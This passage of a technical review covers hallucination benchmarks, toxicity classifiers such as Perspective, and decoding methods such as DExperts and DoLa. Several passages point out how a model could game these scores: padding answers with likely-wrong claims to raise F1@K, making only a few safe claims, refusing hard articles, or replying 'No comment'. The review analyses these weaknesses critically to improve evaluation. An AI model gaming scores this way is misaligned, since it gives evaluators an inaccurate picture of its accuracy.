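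Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE took 28 minutes and cost about 50 cents per answer when its steps ran one after another. SAFE's labels matched those of their annotators on 84.5% of claims, well above the rate for FActScore's automatic grader. Their own grader, BAFE, searches Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only if that fails. It reached 89.3% agreement, taking seven minutes and costing about 7 cents per answer. They suggest that SAFE's extra searches mostly return duplicates and noise.

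LongFact's score also tries to account for omissions. It combines precision with a form of recall, which here means how many supported claims the answer contains relative to a target number, K. With S supported claims out of N, *FactReasoner* (2025) gives the formula as

P = S / N

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is 0 if no claim has support. For example, with K = 64:

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
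|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Long | 48 of 64 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The long answer scores much higher even though it contains 16 unsupported claims and the short one contains only two. Whether it should score higher depends on what the reader wants. The choice of K determines the order, and the short answer scores higher if K is below 22.

Until an answer has K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S / (N + K). As with SimpleQA's F-score, a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. For the short answer, that threshold is about 21%, so adding claims that are wrong three times out of four would raise the score. An intervention that makes answers longer could therefore improve F1@K while adding many errors. FActScore has the opposite weakness, since an intervention could improve it by shortening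 answers, even if that removes useful facts.

K is often the median number of claims that a group of models produced, which reflects how much models tend to write, not how much a good answer should contain. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls such a constant "semi-arbitrary" and instead reports precision and the number of supported claims separately, along with a check that the answer is helpful. Separate results seem better for evaluating interventions because readers can see which measure changed.

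K is exact only when the task fixes the content. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives models a list of claims to include in a text, so K is the number of claims in the list.

A count also treats every supported claim as equally valuable. Jafari and colleagues measure omissions more directly. They retrieve documents about the question, extract a list of facts from them, and have a judge model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and how central it is to the topic. Recall is the share of these facts that the answer covers, weighted by importance. Without the weights, none of the six models covered more than 10.9% of the facts about the people in the biography test. The models covered a larger share of the most important facts. This method would detect the omission from Mary I's story if the retrieved documents mention the missing part.

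By 2025, leading models had little room left to improve on LongFact. In an OpenAI chart of GPT-5-era models without web browsing, the lowest hallucination rates were about 1% on LongFact and 3.7% on FActScore's biographies. The highest rate on the biographies was 37.7%. In the corresponding chart for models with browsing, every rate was below 6%.

### HalluHard

Results on HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, are much less reassuring. It tests specialised knowledge in conversations of several turns and requires the model to cite a source for each factual claim. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding.

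Some of the legal questions come from bar exams. The research questions come from papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have 5 to 30 citations, and half have more than 1,000. After each of the first two replies, a language model playing the user generates a follow-up question based on the conversation.

For the first three subjects, the grader extracts claims that have a citation and samples five from each reply. It then checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails. Unlike SAFE, which uses only search-engine snippets, HalluHard's grader can open web pages and PDFs and read the relevant passages. It can search up to five times for each claim and stops when it has enough evidence.

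For coding, the judge reads the whole reply because a function may be defined elsewhere in it. The judge marks the reply as hallucinated if it finds an invented package, installation command or function, or an invented argument to a real function. The table gives the percentage of claims hallucinated for the first three subjects and the percentage of replies hallucinated for coding.

| Model | Average | Medicine | Research | Law | Coding |
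|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 44.8 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 35.6 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76.8 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 55.7 | 74.6 |

With web search, models score close to the maximum on SimpleQA, but on this test even the best configuration still has a hallucination rate of about 30%. Search helps models find real sources more than it helps them report those sources correctly. On research questions, it reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of claims were still not supported by the source cited. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, that figure was 51.6%. Fan and colleagues note that models often could not open the PDFs they found.

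A true claim counts as hallucinated if its citation is wrong, so the 60% rate for Opus 4.5 without search is not the share of its claims that are false. The judge is strict about citations and rejected one reference because the model gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. A claim also fails if its source supports only part of it. However, the extraction step skips claims without a citation, so a model could state a falsehood without having it checked.

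I doubt Fan and colleagues' argument that sampling five claims per reply stops a model from improving its score by saying little. Sampling keeps the number of graded claims similar, but a model that makes only a few safe claims will still have a lower hallucination rate than one that attempts the difficult parts of the question. The judge also does not count abstentions as hallucinations.

Changing the temperature barely affected the error rates of two models. Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1, and the open model GLM-4.7 stayed between 77.1% and 77.5% at three temperatures. Few of these errors seem to come from random sampling.

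Hallucinations also became more common in later turns, except in coding. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes. There is some direct evidence for this, since 34 of GPT-5.2's 166 incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later, but only 10 of Opus 4.5's 256 did. Follow-up questions may also be harder, because the simulated user is instructed to be specific.

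### How often graders and people agree

Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students spend about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The table compares the students' judgements of whether the source supports each claim with those of several automatic graders. It also shows Zhao and colleagues' results for biographies.

| Grader | Agreement with people, biographies | Agreement with people, research answers |
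|---|---|---|
| FActScore's automatic grader | 70.0% | not tested |
| SAFE | 84.5% | 81.8% |
| BAFE | 89.3% | not tested |
| OpenAI model with web search | not tested | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's judge | not tested | 87.9% |
| One person compared with the other | not reported | 92.5% |

HalluHard's judge comes closest to the two students' level of agreement with each other, but it leads SAFE by only about seven claims from only ten answers. A plausible reason for the lead is that SAFE had not retrieved enough of the source in half of the cases where it was wrong and HalluHard's judge was right. For example, SAFE rejected a claim about leptoquarks, a hypothetical type of particle, because the search snippets showed only that the cited article was a general review, although the full text supported the claim.

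Most of the other disagreements were about strictness, such as whether a fair paraphrase of the source counts as supported. The two students also disagreed about this. In law, one annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 86% of those on content.

A grader's high agreement with people is weaker evidence that it works when nearly all claims deserve the same label. If 90% of the claims in a set of biographies are true, a grader that accepts every claim will agree with people 90% of the time without detecting any errors.

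Random grading errors also make real gains look smaller. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of true claims and wrongly accepts 10% of false ones, an intervention that raises true precision from 60% to 65% will appear to raise it from 58% to 62%. Errors that depend on style are more worrying. For example, if a judge accepts vague claims more readily, an intervention that makes a model vaguer will appear to make it more accurate.

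### Tests that supply the source

Many errors in long answers are hard to grade because nobody knows in advance where the evidence is. Other tests avoid this problem by giving the model a document and checking whether the answer is faithful to that document. These tests measure intrinsic hallucination rather than factual error.

FACTS Grounding gives a model a long document and a request, such as a question about the text or an instruction to summarise part of it. Judge models first check whether the reply adequately addresses the request, and disqualify it if it doesn't, even if it is accurate. They then check whether the document supports the reply. Without the first step, a model could score well by repeating one sentence from the document. That step is still a rather coarse test of completeness, because a reply can address the request and leave out something important.

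FACTS Grounding is now one of four parts of Google's FACTS suite, which has 3,513 examples. The other three test models on questions about images, recall of facts without search (the Wikipedia-based part mentioned in the previous section), and questions that require search. The suite averages the four results, but the separate results are more useful for evaluating an intervention because following a document and recalling a fact are different abilities.

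Vectara runs a leaderboard for summaries. The company sells both HHEM, the detector that grades them, and a product that corrects hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in the results. The articles are private, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking the grades. In the version from late 2025, models summarise over 7,700 articles in fields such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The prompt tells them to use only the article and to keep the summary to at most 20% of the article's length. HHEM gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

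Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which was new and far more capable, had a rate of 13.6%. Several other reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were above 10%.

Summary length could explain part of this difference. Vectara's rate is the share of summaries that HHEM flags, not the share of claims. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, and HHEM flags any summary with at least one such claim, about 5% of summaries with five claims will fail, compared with 18% of those with twenty. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, which helps readers account for this. It also publishes the share of articles that each model summarised, since a model could lower its rate by refusing the difficult ones. But the leaderboard doesn't measure whether a summary includes the article's main points.

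A model's accuracy can vary with the task and the length of its answers, so doing well with a source does not imply doing well without one. Jafari and colleagues also tested Flash-Lite on LongFact. Of the six models tested, it had the lowest precision, 28.6%, and the highest recall, 44.4%, because it wrote very long answers.

FaithEval, a 2024 benchmark on which researchers have also tried steering, shows the difference between faithfulness and truth. Some of its passages lack the answer to the question, and the model should say so. Others contradict each other, and the model should notice the conflict. A third group states something false, like the earlier passage about Google, and the model should answer as the text does. An intervention that makes a model rely more on its input could raise its FaithEval score but also make the model easier to mislead with a false document, so we should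 not count such a gain as a reduction in factual errors.

RAGTruth contains about 18,000 replies from models that were given source material and asked to summarize it, answer questions from it or describe structured data. People marked any words that the source did not support, and researchers use these labels to train and test hallucination detectors. A detector can score candidate replies for reranking, but RAGTruth does not directly measure whether an intervention makes a new model more faithful to its source.

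Existing benchmarks rarely include long documents, partly because people find them hard to annotate. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) introduced the TRIVIA+ benchmark to address this in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. They report that detectors still have much room for improvement, and that an ordinary judge model did about as well as specialised detectors.

### HalluWorld

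*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search for evidence by asking about a constructed world. A program tracks everything in that world, so it can compute the correct answer to each question. The researchers also decide how much of the world the model can see and which source it should trust if two conflict. An answer counts as a hallucination if it is false in the constructed world.

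The simplest worlds are small maps with rooms, doors, objects and hazards such as fire. The model might have to say how many objects are in a room, or what will happen if the character steps on a pressure plate. Some maps contain a notice-board that contradicts what the model has observed, and the model should trust its observations. Other questions are about rooms the model has not seen, so it should answer that it can't determine the answer. There are 839 questions about maps, 350 about chess positions and 529 about records of work on a command line.

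On the maps, GPT-5.5 with reasoning gave wrong answers to 0.4% of questions about what was directly visible, 5.9% of those that required remembering earlier observations and 25.3% of those about the consequences of an action. More reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on 20.1% of the questions about consequences without extended thinking and 25.2% with it. The input format also affected error rates, especially for weaker models. GPT-4o mini's overall error rate was 18.8% with a list of objects and 39.5% with a map drawn in text characters.

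These errors may not all be hallucinations. A model that reads the map correctly but mispredicts how a fire will spread has made a reasoning mistake, which Fan and colleagues would put in a different category. Liu and colleagues report results for each type of question separately, so readers can leave out the types they consider irrelevant.

HalluWorld is especially useful for testing interventions because it scores answers by rules, so a gain cannot come from a judge model's bias toward a certain style. The correct answers are least certain in the command-line part, where GPT-5.4 wrote the questions from records of changes to the files. The main limitation is that the test cannot show whether an intervention helps a model recall facts from training or avoid inventing details in a long biography, because the prompt contains all the relevant information and the model gives a short answer in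 a fixed format.

In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also try to separate the causes of errors. Their 9,448 test items cover missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. They count a reply of the wrong length as a hallucination, which stretches the term too far, but the separate scores are useful. Instruction tuning, training on reasoning problems and adding examples to the prompt all failed to improve scores consistently across the four categories. An average score could hide that a technique had corrected one kind of error and introduced another.

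## Tests of toxic output

Toxicity classifiers can score text without a reference answer or a search for evidence. This makes toxicity much easier to measure than factual errors, but it also makes the result depend heavily on the classifier.

### RealToxicityPrompts

The standard test is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020). The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and cut each in half. The model is given the first half as a prompt, about 12 tokens long on average, and has to continue it. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so the researchers picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic themselves, and studies usually report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately.

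The model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, using top-p sampling with p = 0.9. The Perspective API, a free service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, then gives each continuation a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw trained the classifier on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A continuation that scores above 0.5 counts as toxic.

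Two measures summarise the scores. If sᵢⱼ is the score of continuation i to prompt j, and there are N prompts, then

Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ

Toxicity probability = (number of prompts with maxᵢ sᵢⱼ > 0.5) / N

The first is the average score of the worst continuation. The second is the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation.

Suppose a model continues one prompt five times, and the continuations receive toxicity scores of 0.08, 0.12, 0.31, 0.46 and 0.72. An intervention then lowers the highest score to 0.49 and leaves the other four unchanged.

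| Measure for this prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Toxicity probability | 1 | 0 |
| Share of continuations that are toxic | 20% | 0% |
| Average score | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The toxicity probability drops from 1 to 0, even though four of the five continuations are unchanged and the fifth is just under the threshold.

On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 48% for the smallest GPT-2 model and 50% for GPT-3, which is over a thousand times larger. On toxic prompts, it was 88% and 87%. These figures are not comparable to the much lower error rates in factual tests, because most factual tests grade one answer per question, while toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If each continuation had a 3% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be 1 − 0.97²⁵, or 53%, but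 with ten continuations per prompt it would be only 26%. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for most of the interventions they compared but only ten for the slowest one, which by itself lowers that technique's scores.

RealToxicityPrompts also has no right answers to check continuations against. A model that continued every prompt with "No comment" would have a toxicity score close to zero, just as it would be 100% truthful on TruthfulQA. Researchers therefore often report perplexity as well, which measures how poorly a model predicts a given text. A rise in perplexity on ordinary text shows that an intervention has damaged the model's general ability, but not whether the continuations still fit their prompts.

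### Implicit insults in ToxiGen

Many hateful statements contain no rude words. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen*, a collection of 274,186 statements about 13 groups, including Muslims, women and people with physical disabilities. Half are toxic and half benign, and 98.2% contain no swearwords or slurs. The researchers used GPT-3 to write the statements, prompting it with examples of the kind they wanted.

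For about 14,000 of the statements, the researchers also added a classifier's log-probability for the wrong label to GPT-3's log-probability for each candidate token. This is the controlled-generation formula from the first section, p(y | x) · c(y), with c chosen to favour text that the classifier mislabels.

Classifiers missed some toxic statements in the collection and flagged some harmless ones. Some rated as harmless a claim that members of a group "have been bred to be good at sports and entertainment" but not much else, and some rated as hateful a sentence saying that child abuse, racism and sexism are wrong. People who checked a difficult subset labelled 94.5% of its toxic statements as hate speech.

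ToxiGen is mainly a resource for testing and training classifiers. Additional training on it improved their results on three sets of human-written statements by 7 to 19%. It also helps in interpreting RealToxicityPrompts results. Gehman and colleagues warn that Perspective relies too much on individual words, so an intervention that only removed swearwords could score well on RealToxicityPrompts and leave statements like the one about sports untouched.

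### False alarms and human raters

Perspective and similar classifiers also give high toxicity scores to harmless text that mentions a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", and to text in African-American English. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace this to the training labels. Many annotators do not know the dialect and misread it as toxic. Minorities are also often targets of abuse, so a large share of the toxic examples mention them.

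An intervention guided by such a classifier has the same problem. Xu and colleagues applied four detoxification techniques to GPT-2 Medium. One of them raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in the English more typical of white Americans, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minorities. People who compared the detoxified models' continuations with the original model's found them less toxic, but also found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African-American English.

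Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared Perspective's scores with human ratings. They applied several interventions to a model with 1.4 billion parameters and had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per version. The interventions lowered both the average human toxicity rating and the automatic score. After the strongest interventions, however, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

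As toxic output becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the texts a toxicity classifier flags. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 texts are toxic, it flags 900 of them and 180 harmless ones, so 17% of its alarms are false. If an intervention leaves only 50 toxic texts, the same classifier flags 45 of them and 199 harmless ones, so 82% of its alarms are false. Further reductions in the score may then come from avoiding words the classifier wrongly flags, such as "gay", rather than from reducing abuse.

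False alarms can also create differences between groups. For the most heavily filtered model, the toxicity probability was 22% on tweets in African-American English and 14% on the other tweets, but human ratings of 100 continuations for each group showed no clear difference. The 20-token limit also causes errors, because it can cut a longer word down to "ass".

Gehman and colleagues agreed with the Perspective classifier about toxicity on 88% of 100 web documents but on only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. That is about as often as people agree with the automatic fact graders in the previous section. People also disagree with each other about toxicity. Welbl and colleagues measured agreement between their raters at 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

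These human comparisons tested small base models, and instruction-tuned models may produce different kinds of toxic text. But the false alarms come from the classifier, so they can also affect newer models' scores.

### When the classifier changes

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) resubmitted the RealToxicityPrompts sentences to Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676.

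Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored old outputs of the 37 models in HELM, a broad benchmark whose main toxicity measure is the share of continuations that are toxic. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th place to 23rd. The expected maximum toxicity of a recent detoxification technique fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same text. A new technique can therefore seem to beat an older one by nearly ten points because its developers copied the older technique's score from an earlier paper. The researchers recommend rescoring all the texts in a comparison at the same time.

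Nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

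Their review also reports that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would miss an insult near the end of a long chatbot reply. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Some researchers used Perspective's scores to train a detoxification technique and then used Perspective to grade the result, so the technique could score better by copying the classifier's mistakes. Welbl and colleagues partly avoided this by filtering outputs with a separate classifier.

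Hartmann and colleagues also dispute that a score of 0.7 means a 70% probability that the text is toxic, which is how both Gehman and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues interpret it. Jigsaw calibrated the scores on a set of texts of which half were toxic. If only 2% of texts are toxic and nothing else differs, a score of 0.7 would correspond to a probability of about 5%. The objection seems right. The scores can still be used to rank texts, but their absolute values are a poor measure of how much toxic text a model produces.

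Recent studies have begun to use other classifiers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on an especially difficult subset of RealToxicityPrompts and reported the average score from Detoxify, an open classifier. Their results can't be compared with those from 2020 because the classifier, prompts and measure all differ. The old biases may also remain, since Detoxify's developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions and warn that it rates profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. Detoxify's advantage is that researchers can keep a fixed version and rescore old text with it.

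### Judging the text and checking the world

Despite these faults, a toxicity classifier can give a useful score without any information about the subject of the text, which no fact grader can do. The sentence "The most recent Summer Olympics were in Tokyo" was true in 2023 and false by the end of 2024. A program that reads only the sentence must give it the same score on both dates, so it will be wrong on one of them. The sentence "Only an idiot would ask that" was rude on both dates, so a classifier can give it the same score each time and be right.

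Insults also share more words and phrasings than false statements do, so a classifier trained on rated comments can recognise an insult it has never seen. By contrast, learning when Google was founded does not help a model check the founding date of a Colombian municipality. A judge model can recognise many false statements without looking anything up, but only because it learned the relevant facts in training. It may well lack the same obscure facts as the model it is grading.

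A text can quote an insult in order to report or reject it, and classifiers often label replies to hate speech as hateful. But the quotation marks and the rejection are usually in the text too, so a better classifier that reads the whole passage could take them into account.

Insults that depend on context are a stronger objection. The statement about being bred for sports would be harmless if "they" were greyhounds. The prompt will often show who "they" are, so the classifier needs to read the prompt as well as the output, but it still does not need to check any facts. A slur can also be abusive from an outsider but friendly from a member of the group. Model output is easier to judge in this respect than a forum post, because the speaker is always the model. Welbl and colleagues argue that a model has no group identity and so should not use reclaimed slurs, though they accept that some applications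 may need a different rule.

Toxicity depends partly on the reader as well as the text. Jigsaw's definition refers to readers' reactions, and raters disagree about sarcasm and political anger. Hartmann and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media when toxic posts were removed from their feeds, which Jigsaw's definition would not lead us to expect. However, people react to the same phrases in similar ways often enough for a classifier to learn the pattern from past ratings, while a new factual claim usually needs its own evidence.

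A statement can also be both toxic and false, as many claims about the abilities of ethnic groups are. Detoxification may prevent a factual error by removing such a claim. But it would remove the claim because of its subject and wording, so it might also remove a true sentence about racism.

Some factual errors, however, may be detectable without checking an outside source of facts. DeepSeek-V3's changing answers about Adam Kalai's birthday and o1-preview's results on repeated SimpleQA questions suggest that inconsistent answers are more likely to be wrong. Token probabilities or activations may also indicate likely errors, and an intervention could use any of these signals.

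Detecting inconsistency requires comparing several answers to the same question, and inconsistency indicates guessing rather than falsehood. It could help a model abstain when asked for an obscure birthday. But a model that has learned the myth that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck may repeat it every time, and an intervention that favours consistent answers would then make the myth more likely.

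## Changing the probability of the next word

Token reweighting needs a signal that shows which tokens to raise and which to lower. Most techniques get it by comparing two predictions of the next token, one of which is more likely to have the quality that the developer wants. They then change the model's logits by a multiple of the difference:

new logit = s + α × (s⁺ − s⁻)

Here s is the model's own logit for a token, s⁺ and s⁻ are the token's logits in the wanted and unwanted predictions, and α sets the strength of the change. The change raises a token's logit if s⁺ is greater than s⁻. Most of these techniques also exclude tokens that were very improbable before the change.

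Researchers developed the main versions between 2021 and 2023 and tested them mostly on base models that are now obsolete. The results are of historical interest but provide little evidence about current systems.

### When a contrast helps and when it harms

In many versions, the model's own prediction is also used as the wanted one. If α is 1, a token's new probability is then proportional to p² / q, where p is its probability in the model's own prediction and q is its probability in the unwanted one.

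Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington state, which is Olympia and not the much larger Seattle. With made-up numbers, a successful contrast might look like this:

| Next token | Wanted prediction | Unwanted prediction | After the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 50% | 60% | 20.3% |
| Olympia | 40% | 10% | 78.0% |
| Tacoma | 10% | 30% | 1.6% |

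Greedy decoding from the wanted prediction alone would choose Seattle. After the contrast, it chooses Olympia because Olympia is four times as probable in the wanted prediction as in the unwanted one, while Seattle is slightly less probable in the wanted prediction. Changing the temperature could not have made Olympia the most probable word.

Now suppose that both predictions put Seattle first:

| Next token | Wanted prediction | Unwanted prediction | After the contrast |
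|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 60% | 40% | 75.2% |
| Olympia | 30% | 35% | 21.5% |
| Tacoma | 10% | 25% | 3.3% |

The wanted prediction gives the same mistake a higher probability than the unwanted one does, so the contrast makes the mistake more likely. If the two predictions were identical, the contrast would change nothing. A contrast can therefore correct an error only if the wanted prediction gives the correct word more probability, relative to the mistake, than the unwanted one does. Whether it does depends on where the two predictions come from.

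### DExperts and toxic text

In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained two models to supply the difference. The "expert" was a GPT-2 model further trained on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. The "anti-expert" was further trained on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. The researchers used the general formula above, with s from GPT-2 Large, s⁺ from the expert, s⁻ from the anti-expert and α set to 2. They first dropped every token outside the top-p set of GPT-2 Large, so the contrast could not bring back an unlikely one.

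They tested the technique on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table also gives the output's perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model, which tends to be higher for less fluent text.

| What generated the text | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Expert on its own | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 Large minus anti-expert | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| Full DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

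The expert alone was only slightly less toxic than GPT-2 Large, so the benefit comes from the difference between the two trained models. Both had learned the style of online comments, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share and leaves mainly the toxicity. Without the expert, the subtraction also removes ordinary comment style, which may explain the higher perplexity.

The expert and anti-expert can be much smaller than the model they correct. With versions based on GPT-2 Small, the toxicity probability was 11.8%. The technique also reduced the toxicity probability of GPT-3 Ada from 51.5% to 11.1%, although OpenAI's API returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. An expert and anti-expert trained on about 650 toxic comments for about three minutes on one graphics processor matched the strongest earlier technique in the comparison.

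Jigsaw supplied the training comments and also ran the Perspective classifier that scored the output, so some of the gain may come from copying Jigsaw's labels. Liu and colleagues therefore asked people to compare pairs of continuations. People judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 Large 10% more often than the reverse, and judged the two equally fluent. This result isn't directly comparable to the drop from 52.0% to 12.8% in toxicity probability, which is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic. A toxicity probability of 52% can mean that only about 3% of continuations are toxic, so most of the pairs that people read probably contained no toxic text.

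*STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, tried the same formula without training any models. It ran Llama 3.1 8B three times at every step, once with the normal prompt, once with an instruction to be respectful and once with an instruction to be hostile. The last two runs replaced the expert and anti-expert. The thesis measured how far an answer's Perspective scores were from those of an answer the user had accepted. This distance fell by 12.65% at α = 2.2 but rose by 8.65% at α = 0.25, which suggests that a weak contrast can be worse than none. The evidence is weak because the thesis included no human evaluation and an answer's scores can move closer to those of an accepted answer when it becomes more toxic.

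### Why a false word is a harder target

The same technique is harder to apply with an anti-expert trained on false statements, because few words are reliably false regardless of subject. Swearwords are usually rude in any context, so a model can learn from a few hundred comments to lower their probability everywhere.

In one example from *DoLa*, LLaMA-33B gave 4 July 1776 as the date the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The reference answer is 2 August; Congress adopted the Declaration on 4 July. An intervention that lowered the probability of "July" after every mention of the Declaration would correct the answer about the signing but cause an error when the question is about the adoption.

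Whether a word makes a sentence false can also depend on the words that come after it. The word "arthritis" appears both in the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and in the true sentence "The idea that it causes arthritis is a myth". Token reweighting has to adjust the probability of "arthritis" before the rest of the sentence exists. A toxic sentence, by contrast, often contains at least one word that an intervention can avoid regardless of how the sentence ends.

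There are exceptions. Liu and colleagues use the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where the harmless word "her" would lead towards violence. DExperts can still lower the probability of "her", because the anti-expert also receives the prompt and has learned what tends to follow in abusive text, a pattern that carries over from one story to another.

An anti-expert could be trained to imitate particular myths or a style common in misinformation, and subtracting its predictions might help with those. But for an obscure fact, the prediction it is subtracted from must already contain the right answer. Token reweighting methods aimed at factual accuracy therefore try to find a difference between predictions that reflects the factual information in the model.

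### Contrastive decoding

The adjustment to the next word's probability can come from the gap between a strong and a weak model. *Contrastive Decoding*, which gave the technique its name, paired a large model with a much smaller one from the same family. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (2025) explains that small models are more prone to repetition, grammatical mistakes and drifting off the subject. Subtracting the small model's prediction should reduce those faults in the large one.

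The formula, as *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) gives it, is

score = log p(strong) − log p(weak)

and the token with the highest score comes next. Unlike the general formula, this one does not add the strong model's logit a second time. The weak model's probabilities may also have their own temperature.

A token is considered only if its probability in the strong model is large enough, commonly at least one-tenth that of the most likely token. Without such a rule, a nonsense token whose probability rose from 0.001% in the weak model to 0.1% in the strong one would have a ratio of 100 and outrank Olympia, whose ratio in the first example above is 4. The rule also keeps easy choices intact. If both models give the word "the" a probability of 95%, its score is zero, but it is still chosen because no other token can reach the 9.5% threshold.

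*Contrastive Decoding* (2022) measured the quality of the generated text but not its factual accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model continuing news articles scored 0.69 for coherence with contrastive decoding and 0.60 with top-p sampling. There was no particular reason to expect the technique to correct facts, since a larger model can also assign a popular myth a higher probability than a smaller model does. Chuang and colleagues tested contrastive decoding on TruthfulQA when they introduced their own technique, DoLa.

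### DoLa and the layers of one model

DoLa (short for "decoding by contrasting layers") needs only one model. It computes logits from an earlier layer as well as from the last one, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The score resembles that of contrastive decoding:

score = log q(last layer) − log q(earlier layer)

Tokens again need at least one-tenth of the top token's probability in the last layer. A softmax over the scores gives the final probabilities.

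When LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" kept changing in the upper layers. Its predictions for words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, had settled by the middle layers. Chuang and colleagues infer that the upper layers add factual knowledge, so subtracting a lower layer's predictions should amplify that knowledge.

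Because the changes happen at different depths for different tokens, DoLa picks the earlier layer afresh each time. It chooses the layer whose prediction differs most from that of the last layer, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / A) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / A)

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, A is their average, and the sums run over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. DoLa searches only one range of layers for each task. The researchers divided the layers into two to four ranges and used questions with known answers to choose the best one. The highest range worked best on TruthfulQA, but the lowest worked best on longer passages and reasoning problems. Someone using DoLa on new questions has to decide which of these tasks the questions resemble.

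The table compares ordinary decoding, contrastive decoding with LLaMA-7B as the weak model, and DoLa on full written answers to TruthfulQA questions. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model graded the answers. "Declined" is the share of answers that said "I have no comment".

| Model | Decoding | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | Ordinary | 38.8% | 32.4% | 6.7% |
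| LLaMA-13B | Contrastive | 55.3% | 44.4% | 20.3% |
| LLaMA-13B | DoLa | 48.8% | 44.6% | 2.1% |
| LLaMA-33B | Ordinary | 62.5% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| LLaMA-33B | Contrastive | 81.5% | 36.7% | 62.7% |
| LLaMA-33B | DoLa | 56.4% | 49.1% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | Ordinary | 50.2% | 34.8% | 19.1% |
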